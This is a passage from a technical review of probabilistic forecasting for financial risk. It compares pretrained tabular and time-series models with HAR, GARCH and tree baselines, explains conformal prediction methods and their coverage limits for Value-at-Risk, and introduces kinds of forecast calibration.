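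The same two models lead under all three scores, but the order below them changes. TabICLv2 trails the TabPFN version trained on squared error in RMSE but leads it on both probabilistic scores, and the forest beats the boosted trees only in RMSE. Many of these changes are small. With 51 models and 101 datasets, the benchmark's significance test can distinguish two models only when their mean ranks differ by about eight. The gap between the pretrained models and the trees is much larger than that.

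Twenty of the 51 entries are copies of TabPFN-2.5 that differ only in the score used for fine-tuning. The best copy used the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which adds up the log score over all thresholds, whereas the CRPS adds up the Brier score. It therefore penalises a forecast more heavily for giving almost no probability to the actual outcome. This copy came third under all three scores in the table, and its mean rank in CRPS was 11.1, against 18.2 for the original. The copy fine-tuned on the 90% interval score did worse on that score than the logarithmic copy, with a mean rank of 15.5 against 10.7.

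The improvements are consistent but small. In their companion study, Landsgesell and colleagues found that further training on squared error lowered RMSE by about 1% on average. They suggest tuning the training score like any other setting, but haven't established why a mismatched score sometimes works better.

ScoringBench is weak evidence about markets. Its training sets have at most 2,400 rows, which may favour pretrained models, although reruns with up to 8,000 rows in total gave similar rankings. A few of its datasets are economic series, but the cross-validation ignores dates, so a model can train on rows that come after the ones it forecasts.

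### Coverage on average and in the worst region

A model can have a good average score even if its intervals fail in some conditions. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TABRELIBENCH*, tested for this on 81 regression datasets. They used half of the test cases to find the range of a single feature where the 90% intervals had the worst coverage (the share of outcomes inside the interval). On the other half, they measured coverage overall and in that range.

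The table gives medians over the datasets. The CRPS is relative to the standard deviation of the training outcomes. The coverage error is the sum of the overall deviation from 90% coverage and the deviation in the worst region, in percentage points.

| Model | R² | CRPS | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | 0.899 | none | none |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 0.881 | 0.134 | 5.6 |
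| Causilo (pretrained) | 0.885 | 0.143 | 5.0 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 0.871 | 0.145 | 5.4 |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned) | 0.846 | 0.168 | 11.3 |
| BART (Bayesian trees) | 0.846 | 0.195 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (tuned) | 0.736 | 0.244 | 23.7 |

LimiX-2, the best point forecaster, returned no distribution in this comparison. The pretrained models that did return one had close to 90% coverage without correction, and their intervals were narrower than BART's, which were too wide on average. XGBoost is probably a poor baseline because it had to fit 199 quantiles in at most 256 rounds of training, and its low R² suggests that it fit them poorly.

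Every model covered a smaller share of outcomes in its worst region than overall. For a risk manager, that region could be the most turbulent days. An interval that covers 80% of outcomes on the most volatile fifth of days and 92.5% on the rest has an average coverage of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two common remedies. Averaging more copies of a forecast improved the CRPS but did not reliably improve calibration. Adjusting the intervals with conformal prediction did little for the pretrained models and did not consistently close the coverage gap in the worst region. Coverage errors were largest in datasets with few training rows, or few rows per feature, and R² did not predict them well. The benchmark excludes time series, so it tests pretrained models under easier conditions than financial markets do.

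### Index futures

Financial tests have focused mainly on the centre of the distribution. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) combined five models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex), four kinds of input, four horizons from 5 to 120 minutes and two markets, Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. Each model received the last 400 one-minute bars, except that one kind of input used 400 bars of equal trading volume instead. Upadhyay froze the analysis plan before opening the test data, but recorded it locally rather than in an outside registry.

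No model beat a forecast of no change in any of the 160 combinations, as measured by the mean absolute error of the forecast median. The closest model's error was 0.7% larger than the no-change forecast's, and some models' errors were many times larger. The result was the same in all 120 combinations tested on a second sample of 39 days in September and October 2026.

This is strong evidence against trading on the medians, but it is mainly a test of point forecasts. The true median of a five-minute return is close to zero, so even the median of a perfect distribution forecast would barely beat a forecast of no change. A model can fail this test and still forecast the spread of returns well.

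Kronos is a model pretrained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices and volumes, and it returns sampled paths. In Upadhyay's results, about 18 of the 20 paths drawn for each forecast typically pointed in the same direction. If direction is close to a coin toss, only about 12 should agree, so the sampled distributions were far too confident. On the Nasdaq contract, the error of the paths' median was 1.72 times that of a forecast of no change.

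Kronos nevertheless looked skilful on one measure, the rank correlation between its 30-minute forecasts and the outcomes within each day, which averaged 0.19. Upadhyay showed that always forecasting a return to the recent average price scores 0.35 on this measure, and about 0.33 on the same data after every one-minute return is given a random sign. On a day when the price happens to rise, the early prices are low compared with the rest of the day, so low prices tend to come before rises within a day even if nobody could have predicted the rises. With all days pooled, the correlation for Kronos was −0.03.

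The study also checked how sensitive its tests were by planting a pattern in artificial series. When the sign of each one-minute return repeated with 80% probability, a forecaster who knew the rule lowered the five-minute error by 7% to 9%, and most of the pretrained models lowered it by 2% to 5%. When the probability was below about 60%, the tests rarely detected an improvement even for the forecaster who knew the rule. The tests could therefore have missed a small predictable effect in the real data.

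### Realised volatility

Volatility is more predictable, so a pretrained model has more to find. In Upadhyay's study, Moirai 2.0 beat HAR, the regression on daily, weekly and monthly volatility, at forecasting five-minute volatility on both markets. The loss was QLIKE, a standard measure for variance forecasts. With $v$ for the realised variance and $h$ for the forecast, it is

$$\frac{v}{h} - \log\frac{v}{h} - 1 .$$

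Moirai's loss was 2.9% below HAR's on the Nasdaq contract and 1.9% below on the S&P 500 contract. But Upadhyay divided this version's input returns by an exponentially weighted moving average of past volatility and scaled its forecasts back up by the same average. The moving average alone had a loss 4.5% and 3.2% below HAR's on the two contracts, respectively, so Moirai made the moving average's forecast slightly worse. Moirai's 80% intervals covered about 81% of outcomes, which is the study's most direct evidence on calibration. At 30 minutes and longer, no model beat HAR.

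In July 2026, Brini ran a broader comparison of nine pretrained and eight econometric models, which forecast the realised volatility of 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts over 1, 5 and 22 days. The main benchmark was HAR in logarithms. Six of the nine pretrained models never beat it on average QLIKE. Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest with under a million weights, beat it at every horizon. At one day, however, its loss was only 1.6% below the benchmark's, the best result of the nine, while the worst model's loss was 53.5% above it.

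Much of the difference comes from the level of the forecasts. Several pretrained models beat the benchmark on squared error, but they tend to forecast a lower variance. QLIKE, like the log score, penalises underestimating variance more than overestimating it.

One plausible cause is that many time-series models output a median. Realised variance is skewed to the right, so its median is below its mean. If the logarithm of tomorrow's variance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median is 12% below the mean. With normal returns, a 1% VaR based on a variance 12% too low has exceptions on about 1.4% of days.

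Brini therefore recalibrated the forecasts by regressing realised variance on forecast variance, using the intercept and slope to correct the level. At the one-day horizon, this made several other pretrained models as accurate as Tiny Time Mixers. Adjusting the level of every model's forecasts, including the econometric ones, removed Tiny Time Mixers' advantage at one and five days. Recalibration takes little computation compared with training a model, and anyone turning these forecasts into a risk limit should probably try it first.

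For an investor who adjusts positions to keep volatility constant, the advantage was worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs. The more practical result is that the average of the Tiny Time Mixers and logarithmic HAR forecasts matched the best single model, because the two models make different errors.

### Does training on financial data help?

The obvious way to adapt a model that learned from weather and retail sales is to train it further on market data. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025; revised November 2026) tests this on daily stock returns above the risk-free rate, with data from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. It compares public models used as they are, the same models fine-tuned on returns, and models of the same kinds trained from scratch on financial data, with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, as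 the benchmark.

For US stocks, the public version of Chronos had an R² of −46.9% with five days of history and −1.4% with 512 days, while CatBoost's R² was close to zero in both cases. Fine-tuning Chronos greatly improved its results with short histories but slightly worsened the 512-day result, to −1.9%.

Fine-tuning didn't improve the rankings of stocks, which matter more to an investor. Portfolios that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short those with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 2.92 with the public model and 512 days of history. With the fine-tuned model, the ratio was at most 0.07 at any length of history, before trading costs. Training from scratch on financial data gave 5.42 at 512 days, compared with 6.39 for CatBoost. A small version of TimesFM reached 7.62 after training on global returns and data on company characteristics.

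These Sharpe ratios are far from what an investor could earn, because the portfolios trade every day and give tiny companies the same weight as large ones. At a trading cost of 0.4%, every model in Rahimikia and colleagues' cost tables lost money, and only some made a profit at 0.2%. The comparison between training methods is more useful than the size of the ratios. Training from scratch is also a cleaner test, because a public model may have learned from data that overlap with the test period, while Rahimikia and colleagues retrain each year on past data only.

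The public Kronos model was pretrained on a huge collection of market prices, but its error on Nasdaq futures was 1.72 times that of a forecast of no change. Further training on those futures raised the ratio to 1.99. Training the same architecture on them from scratch lowered it to 1.10, and to 1.08 after tuning. Financial pretraining by itself is evidently not enough to beat a forecast of no change.

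The case for fine-tuning is stronger for volatility and quantiles. Brini cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which TimesFM needed fine-tuning to compete with HAR on 21 share indices. In 2024, Goel and colleagues also tested TimesFM on VaR for the S&P 100 index and its member shares. After fine-tuning, its exception rates were closer to the intended ones than those of GARCH and other standard models, and its pinball loss was about as low as that of the best standard model. It was less accurate without fine-tuning.

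The two sets of results plausibly differ because fine-tuning can teach a model the scale and tails of returns, which are stable enough to learn, while ranking stocks by expected return depends on a much weaker signal. A bank considering a pretrained model for risk limits therefore has some reason to fine-tune it, but also to compare it with a recalibrated HAR or GARCH forecast on the same days.

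## Conformal prediction

Brini corrected the level of pretrained models' forecasts by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, without retraining the models. Conformal prediction does something similar for intervals. The analyst takes any model, measures its recent errors and uses them to set the width of the next interval. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer laid out the theory in a 2005 book. Coverage is guaranteed for any model, however bad, and any distribution, however fat its tails, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Market data don't satisfy this assumption.

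### From nine errors to an interval

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Forecast the cases in another part, the calibration set, and record a score for each, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up.
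4. For a new case, add this score to the forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose a model's nine absolute calibration errors, in percentage points, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.6. For 80% coverage the rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 1.4. If the model forecasts a return of 0.1% for tomorrow, the interval runs from −1.3% to 1.5%.

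High coverage requires many calibration errors. With nine errors, a 90% interval uses the ninth in increasing order, which is the largest. A 95% interval would need a tenth, so the only interval with guaranteed 95% coverage is the whole real line. A VaR needs a bound on only one side, so the score is each day's loss minus the forecast, which is negative on most days. For a 99% bound, the rank $\lceil 0.99(n+1) \rceil$ is at most $n$ only when $n$ is at least 99. With exactly 99 errors, the bound depends on the largest one.

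In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited thirteen packages and found that two forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, build 90% intervals from two past errors by default. Two errors are too few for 90% coverage, because the larger of them exceeds a third error only two times in three. In his tests, these intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes.

### Why the ranked error works

If tomorrow's error and the nine calibration errors are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from one to ten among them, leaving ties aside. It is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is eight or lower, which has probability 8/10. In general, using the $k$th smallest of $n$ calibration errors gives coverage of $k/(n+1)$, and rounding $k$ up keeps the coverage at or above the target. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any model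 and any error distribution. The extra one in $n+1$ counts tomorrow's error. Without it, the ordinary 80th percentile of nine errors lies between the seventh and eighth smallest and covers only about 74%.

The guarantee is an average over cases and over the calibration sets that the analyst might have drawn, but a bank has just one calibration set. With 99 independent calibration errors, the true exception rate of a 99% VaR bound averages 1% across possible sets, but it exceeds 2% whenever none of the 99 errors comes from the worst 2% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. More calibration data make such a high exception rate less likely.

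### Scores that widen with the market

When the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, on calm and turbulent days alike. One remedy is to divide each error by the spread that the model forecast for that day, then multiply the score at the chosen rank by today's spread. This is almost the same as filtered historical simulation, which risk managers had in the 1990s without the conformal coverage theorem. If the spreads come from a GARCH model and the errors come from days not used to fit it, the two methods differ only in the rank they use. With 500 scaled errors, the conformal 99% bound uses the fifth-largest loss, while an ordinary percentile uses roughly the sixth.

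Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, starts from a model that forecasts a lower quantile $\hat q_{lo}$ and an upper quantile $\hat q_{hi}$. The score is

$$s = \max(\hat q_{lo} - y,\; y - \hat q_{hi}),$$

the distance by which the outcome $y$ fell outside the forecast band, or minus the distance to the nearer edge if it fell inside. With a band from −1.6% to 1.7%, a return of −2.1% scores 0.5, and a return of 0.4% scores −1.3. If the ranked score is 0.3, the analyst moves both ends of the next band outward by 0.3 points. If it is negative, the band was too wide and both ends move inward. The quantile model, which may be a network or a set of trees, provides the daily variation in width, and the conformal step corrects its average level.

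Moving both ends of the interval by the same amount guarantees total coverage but not coverage in each tail. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, simulated a distribution with a long lower tail, and this method's 90% intervals covered 91.1% of outcomes. Nearly all the misses were at the bottom, so a trader using the lower end as a 5% VaR would have had exceptions on 8.9% of days. They instead calibrate a bound for each tail and use the range between the two bounds. This reduced the misses at the bottom to 4.6% and made the intervals 13% wider.

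### A whole distribution from past errors

The errors can also give a full predictive distribution if the analyst keeps their signs. Suppose the nine errors above, as outcome minus forecast, were −2.6, −1.1, −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. Adding each to tomorrow's forecast of 0.1% gives nine possible returns from −2.5% to 1.5%, which divide the number line into ten gaps. By the ranking argument, tomorrow's return is equally likely to fall in any of the ten, so the cumulative probability rises by a tenth at each point. This is a conformal predictive distribution, and the analyst can read any interval or quantile from it, with probabilities accurate to the nearest tenth.

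The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score, can grade the forecast distribution. If tomorrow's return is −1.9%, two points below the point forecast, its average distance from the nine values is 2.0. Subtracting half the average distance between pairs of values, 0.63, gives a CRPS of 1.37, against 2.0 for the point forecast alone. Manokhin gives a similar formula that needs only sorted errors and avoids comparing every forecast with every error. In his audit, he also found that the crepes package returned a CRPS of 7.19 where the true value was 2.19, because it multiplied one term by the forecast spread twice.

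With nine past errors, conformal prediction puts a tenth of the probability below the lowest error, and the errors cannot be used to estimate how far down that probability extends. The 1% quantile is therefore undefined with fewer than 99 errors, and the expected shortfall is undefined at any sample size unless the analyst assumes a shape for the tail. The basic method also gives the distribution the same shape and width every day. Dividing each error by the spread forecast for that day lets the width change, but not the shape.

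### Markets are not exchangeable

Shuffling a year of daily returns would destroy the volatility clusters, so the order of the returns carries information. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the case where the calibration set comes from a quiet period and the forecasts from a turbulent one. In the earlier example, returns were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5% on calm days and 1.5% on turbulent ones. A 90% interval calibrated on calm days extends 0.82% either side of zero and covers only 42% of returns on turbulent days.

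Stocker and colleagues prove that dependence alone makes the standard method's coverage fall only slightly short if the series keeps the same long-run distribution and the influence of past values fades quickly enough. A long calibration set then includes calm and turbulent periods in about the right proportions. A lasting change in the distribution is a more serious problem, and their bound guarantees little in that case.

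The simplest repair is a rolling window. In *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, Aich, Aich and Jain (2025) calibrate a quantile model on the most recent 60 observations, after refitting it at every step on the 192 observations before them. A short window keeps the errors relevant but leaves too few for a 99% bound, which would require the 61st smallest of 60 errors.

Weights are a gentler way to forget. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, gives the error of day $i$ the weight

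$$w_i = e^{-\lambda(t-i)} \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_t\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

on day $t$. The first factor favours recent days. The second favours days in a similar regime, where $z$ contains the past month's realised volatility and the average size of the last week's returns. At $\lambda$ = 0.005, an error from 200 days ago counts 37% as much as a fresh one, and 22% as much if its regime is also one bandwidth $h$ away from today's. The analyst then takes a weighted quantile, at a level slightly above 99% to allow for the new observation.

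Discounting old errors quickly makes tail bounds more conservative. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, the recency weights of all past days add up to only about 99.5, barely enough for a 99% bound, so the rule picks nearly the largest error in the window. When Schmitt raised $\lambda$ from 0.002 to 0.01 on top of historical simulation, the exception rate dropped to 0.29% and the average VaR rose to 7.44%. If the weights add up to less than 99, the exact rule returns an infinite bound. Schmitt's formula uses the largest past error instead, the same shortcut that Manokhin criticises in one of the packages.

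Schmitt also proves that, if the errors are independent once the regimes are known, the coverage shortfall is at most twice the weighted average total variation distance between the past error distributions and today's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This limit is loose. If all past errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.0 and today's has a standard deviation of 1.1, the distance is 0.046. The theorem then guarantees only about 90% coverage for a 99% prediction bound, although the actual coverage would be 98.3%. The theorem is useful for seeing what the weights trade off, but less useful for deciding how much capital to hold.

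### Moving the target after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, gives up on making the errors comparable and reacts to misses. It replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is one after a miss and zero after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, a miss moves the working level from 5% to 5% + 0.01 × (5% − 100%) = 4.05%, and a hit moves it to 5.05%. A lower level means a wider interval, and nineteen hits cancel one miss.

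ACI responds mildly to a single miss. For normal errors, lowering the working level from 5% to 4.05% widens the interval by less than 5%, whereas the GARCH forecast in the earlier example widened by 48% after a 4% fall. ACI responds strongly only after repeated misses. After six in a row, the working level is −0.70%, which no finite interval can satisfy, so the method returns the whole real line until enough hits have raised the level above zero.

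This is also why it has a guarantee without exchangeability. As Cuonzo and Deliu state it, the share of misses over $N$ forecasts differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma N},$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting level, whatever the market does. With $\alpha_1$ = 5% and a step of 0.01, the limit after 1,000 days is 9.6 percentage points, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 14.6%. Getting the limit below one point takes 10,000 days, or about forty years. A step of 0.05 lowers the limit after 1,000 days to 2 points, but one miss then moves the level from 5% to 0.25%, where a finite interval needs at least 399 calibration errors.

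Conformal prediction guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses. A forecaster could achieve exactly 95% coverage by issuing the whole real line as the interval on nineteen days out of every twenty and an empty interval on the twentieth. Average coverage could also be correct if every miss fell in the same crisis, as long as enough quiet days surrounded it.

Small changes in the code can remove the guarantee. Manokhin found that two packages, MAPIE and TorchCP, keep the working level inside fixed limits, presumably to avoid infinite intervals, so a miss near a limit can move the level by less than a full step. On three drifting series with a 10% target, MAPIE's version missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes, where the theorem allows at most 10.6%. On independent data, the versions with and without limits behaved alike, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the fault.

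Because the step size is hard to choose, Gibbs and Candès later proposed DtACI, which runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with lower recent pinball loss.

### No guarantee for a particular day

A bank would prefer 99% coverage on days like today to 99% coverage on average. Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues in 2021, showed that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method did guarantee 99% coverage at every value of a continuous feature such as volatility. Returns might be a thousand times larger within some range of volatility too narrow to appear in the past data. The data would look the same whether or not such a range existed, so the method would have to allow for one anywhere, with returns of any size. Its intervals would therefore need to have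 infinite expected length.

An interval can therefore reach its target coverage on average but fall short in the worst conditions, as in the earlier tests of pretrained models. If the calibration set has equal numbers of the calm and turbulent days above, the 90% interval covers nearly every calm day and 80% of turbulent ones.

The result doesn't rule out coverage within a few groups fixed in advance, such as low, medium and high volatility. The analyst calibrates each group separately, which takes at least 99 errors per group for a 99% bound. If crisis days are 2% of trading days, collecting 99 of them takes almost twenty years, and the guarantee would still depend on the next crisis resembling the earlier ones. On the first day of a new kind of crisis, a conformal bound has no distribution-free guarantee of coverage. A GARCH model can provide coverage on each individual day, but only if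 its assumed variance equation and shock distribution are both correct.

### Repairing weak forecasts

Conformal correction helps most when the original forecast is poor. Schmitt tested the correction on 99% VaR forecasts for a broad US share index over 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to the end of 2024. The original forecasts came from historical simulation, a GARCH model with t-distributed shocks, and boosted trees trained on quantiles. The table gives the exception rate (target 1%) and, after the slash, the average VaR as a percentage of the portfolio.

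| Correction | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83% / 3.41 | 1.94% / 2.60 | 4.05% / 1.98 |
| Sliding window | 1.71% / 4.30 | 0.97% / 3.29 | 0.91% / 3.72 |
| ACI | 1.48% / 4.57 | 1.14% / 3.30 | 1.14% / 3.79 |
| Recency weights | 0.86% / 4.93 | 0.86% / 3.25 | 0.91% / 3.75 |
| Recency and regime weights | 0.63% / 5.21 | 0.63% / 3.81 | 0.80% / 3.13 |

Conformal prediction improved the trees most clearly, cutting their exceptions from four times the intended number to roughly the right number. For the GARCH model, recency weights reduced exceptions from 34 to 15 but raised the VaR by 25%. Adding regime weights to GARCH raised the VaR further and made the bound too cautious. The bootstrap interval for the resulting exception rate is 0.17% to 0.80%, entirely below the target.

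Regime weights were most useful with historical simulation, which adapts slowly. In the most volatile fifth of days, the exception rate was 2.29% with ACI, 1.14% with recency weights, and 0.86% with recency and regime weights together. These rates represent eight, four and three days, so the ranking would be fragile if it were based on this index alone. On sixteen further US portfolios, with the settings unchanged, the rates averaged 1.64%, 1.21% and 0.82%. Schmitt attributes the difference to ACI widening its bound only after a run of misses, while the regime weights react as soon as volatility rises.

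Historical simulation's exceptions still came in clusters after every correction. Schmitt concludes that a conformal layer complements a model of changing risk but can't replace one. Schmitt doesn't report pinball loss, so the results show which bounds had the right number of exceptions and how much capital they required, but not which was the better forecast.

Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, asks how far the correction should grow with measured volatility. If $\hat q$ is the forecast quantile and $v$ a volatility measure, the corrected forecast is

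$$\hat q + c\,v^{\rho},$$

where $c$ comes from the ranked past errors. At $\rho$ = 0 the correction is the same every day. At $\rho$ = 1 it doubles when measured volatility doubles, and at $\rho$ = 0.5 it grows by 41%. A high $\rho$ is better if the volatility measure is good, and worse if the measure reacts too slowly in a crisis.

Zhong made 10,380 forecasts of 5% VaR for six exchange-traded funds holding shares, gold and US government bonds. Uncorrected quantile regression had exceptions 22.1% of the time on stressed days. Correction lowered the rate to 5.9% with $\rho$ = 0 and 5.1% with $\rho$ = 1. When Zhong cut the volatility measure to 40% of its value on stressed days, the rate for $\rho$ = 1 rose to 6.9%, while the rate for $\rho$ = 0 stayed at 5.9%. Zhong chose the size of the cut, so the experiment shows the direction of the risk but not how often it occurs.

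Cuonzo and Deliu also tested tail-specific bounds on market data, forecasting the 10% quantile of daily returns for an S&P 500 fund from 2018 to 2025, and for a leveraged technology fund and an energy fund from 2019 to 2021. Too many returns fell below the bound from GARCH with t-distributed shocks, and below the two-sided conformal intervals around it. Calibrating the lower bound separately with DtACI came closest to the target. Three funds are a small sample, and the 10% level is much easier to calibrate than the 1% level because it gives about 25 exceptions a year.

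### Against a good volatility model

A starting forecast that already tracks volatility and has an accurate tail leaves little to correct. The table shows Zhong's results for $\rho$ = 1, with the pinball loss multiplied by 1,000.

| Forecast | Exceptions, before and after | Average VaR, before and after | Pinball loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 9.25%, 4.63% | 1.80%, 2.28% | 1.791, 1.526 |
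| Historical simulation | 5.98%, 4.99% | 1.88%, 2.08% | 1.598, 1.469 |
| GARCH with t shocks | 4.72%, 4.72% | 3.23%, 2.36% | 2.137, 1.650 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 4.97%, 4.68% | 2.05%, 2.23% | 1.415, 1.464 |
| Past returns rescaled by a GARCH-style volatility | 5.16%, 4.72% | 2.01%, 2.15% | 1.384, 1.415 |

The two forecasts at the bottom were the best before correction, and correction made both worse. No weaker forecast matched them after correction. The GARCH model with t shocks is a poor example of its kind. Its average VaR was more than 50% larger than that of filtered historical simulation, yet it had exceptions on 14.5% of stressed days, so something probably went wrong in the fitting.

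Aich and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with volatility models, on thirteen series of share indices, cryptocurrencies, commodities and exchange rates. They made 1,448 forecasts for each series between January 2019 and May 2025, with a 95% coverage target. Their method, TCP, is conformalised quantile regression that can widen the band but never narrow it, and its intervals differed from those of the ordinary version on only 3.7% of forecasts. The table shows the results for the S&P 500. The interval score, where lower is better, multiplies the distance of a miss by 40 at this coverage level.

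| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score | Coverage, February to April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree quantiles, uncorrected | 83.8% | 3.16 | 9.72 | 38.2% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95.1% | 5.18 | 7.11 | 80.0% |
| ACI | 94.4% | 5.22 | 6.94 | 90.9% |
| GARCH with t shocks | 95.0% | 4.61 | 6.14 | 94.5% |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 | 5.99 | 94.5% |
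| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 5.07 | 8.67 | 65.5% |

The conformal methods did very well on average coverage. Over the thirteen series, conformalised quantile regression missed its target coverage by 0.33 percentage points on average, against 0.55 for GARCH. But its intervals on the S&P 500 were 12% wider than GARCH's, and they were wide at the wrong times. In the 2020 crash the uncorrected band was hardly wider than usual, 3.19 points against 3.16, so the extra width had to come from the conformal step, which could widen the band only after errors had occurred. In 52 comparisons between TCP and four volatility models, the volatility model had a significantly better interval score in 42, and TCP in none.

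The lower tail shows the weakness that Cuonzo and Deliu describe. TCP missed 69 S&P 500 returns, 49 of them on the downside, where a balanced interval would have missed about 36. Filtered historical simulation missed 36 there. GARCH with t shocks missed 56, which suggests that its symmetric distribution was too thin on the loss side. A conformal layer can correct this, as it probably did in Schmitt's GARCH results, and filtered historical simulation corrects it too.

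The comparison was somewhat uneven because the conformal methods used untuned trees trained on 192 observations. Applying the same correction to the GARCH model would have been a fairer test of conformal prediction itself. Another weakness is that some of the cryptocurrency returns may span several days, because all thirteen series share the same dates.

Volatility models do not always do better. On gold in the spring of 2020, GARCH covered only 70.9% of returns and TCP covered 87.3%, though the sample had just 55 observations. Fantazzini (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for computing Market Risk Measures*, compared four versions of ACI with GARCH and with models based on the daily price range, on four thousand crypto-assets, and reports "notable efficacy" for ACI. Many small coins have short histories with abrupt breaks, which make a GARCH model hard to fit, so ACI may be most useful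 for them because it simply reacts to misses. Cuonzo and Deliu object that he took the lower end of a two-sided interval as the VaR, so the guarantee didn't cover the loss tail separately.

Outside finance, whether conformal intervals beat a model's own intervals depends on the conformal method. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) used an ordinary linear time-series model to forecast more than 3,000 monthly sales series up to a year ahead. Split conformal intervals calibrated separately for each horizon had the best interval scores, followed by the model's own Gaussian intervals and then adaptive conformal inference (ACI).

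None of the conformal methods tested by Aich and colleagues produces an expected shortfall, which is a further limitation when calculating bank capital. The volatility models they tested all do, because each specifies the shape of the tail.

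## Testing whether a predictive distribution is calibrated

Proper scores only rank forecasts. A bank that uses a forecast to set limits also needs calibration, which means events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. There are several kinds of calibration, and a forecast can satisfy the weaker ones without containing much information.

### From weak to strong calibration

In the earlier example, returns are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5% on calm days and 1.5% on turbulent days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster who ignores volatility forecasts the same distribution every day, an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. The table shows which of four kinds of calibration this forecast has.

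| Kind | Requirement | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The average of all the forecast distributions matches the distribution of all outcomes | passes |
| Probabilistic | Outcomes fall below the forecast $p$-quantile on a share $p$ of days, for every $p$ | passes |
| Auto-calibration | On days with the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast | passes |
| Conditional on information | Given what was known beforehand, outcomes follow the forecast | fails |

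The constant forecast puts the 1% VaR at 3.08%. Losses exceed this on 2% of turbulent days and almost never on calm days, so the overall rate is 1%. The forecast is also auto-calibrated, meaning that $P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y)$ for every $y$, because $F$ never changes and conditioning on it therefore groups all days together. It fails a calibration test only if the test separates the days by volatility.

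*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) shows how these and several intermediate kinds of calibration are related. Auto-calibration implies both marginal and probabilistic calibration, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose a second forecaster confuses the two kinds of day and forecasts a standard deviation of 1.5% on calm days and 0.5% on turbulent ones. The average of the forecasts is still the correct mixture, so they are marginally calibrated. But they are not probabilistically calibrated, because losses exceed the forecast 1% VaR on about 22% of turbulent days, or 11% of all days.

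Calibration given everything known beforehand is the strongest kind, but it cannot be fully verified. A tester has to choose a few pieces of information, such as recent volatility or whether an exception occurred the day before, and check whether they predict the forecast's errors.

### The sharpest forecast that is still calibrated

A constant forecast can be calibrated, so calibration can't be the only aim. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose choosing the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Sharpness alone isn't enough either, since a forecast that tomorrow's return will be exactly 0.03% is as sharp as possible but probably wrong.

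They illustrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changed every time. The ideal forecaster knew the mean, and the unconditional forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "unfocused" forecaster averaged the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts were too high, another's too low, and the third's too wide.

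| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

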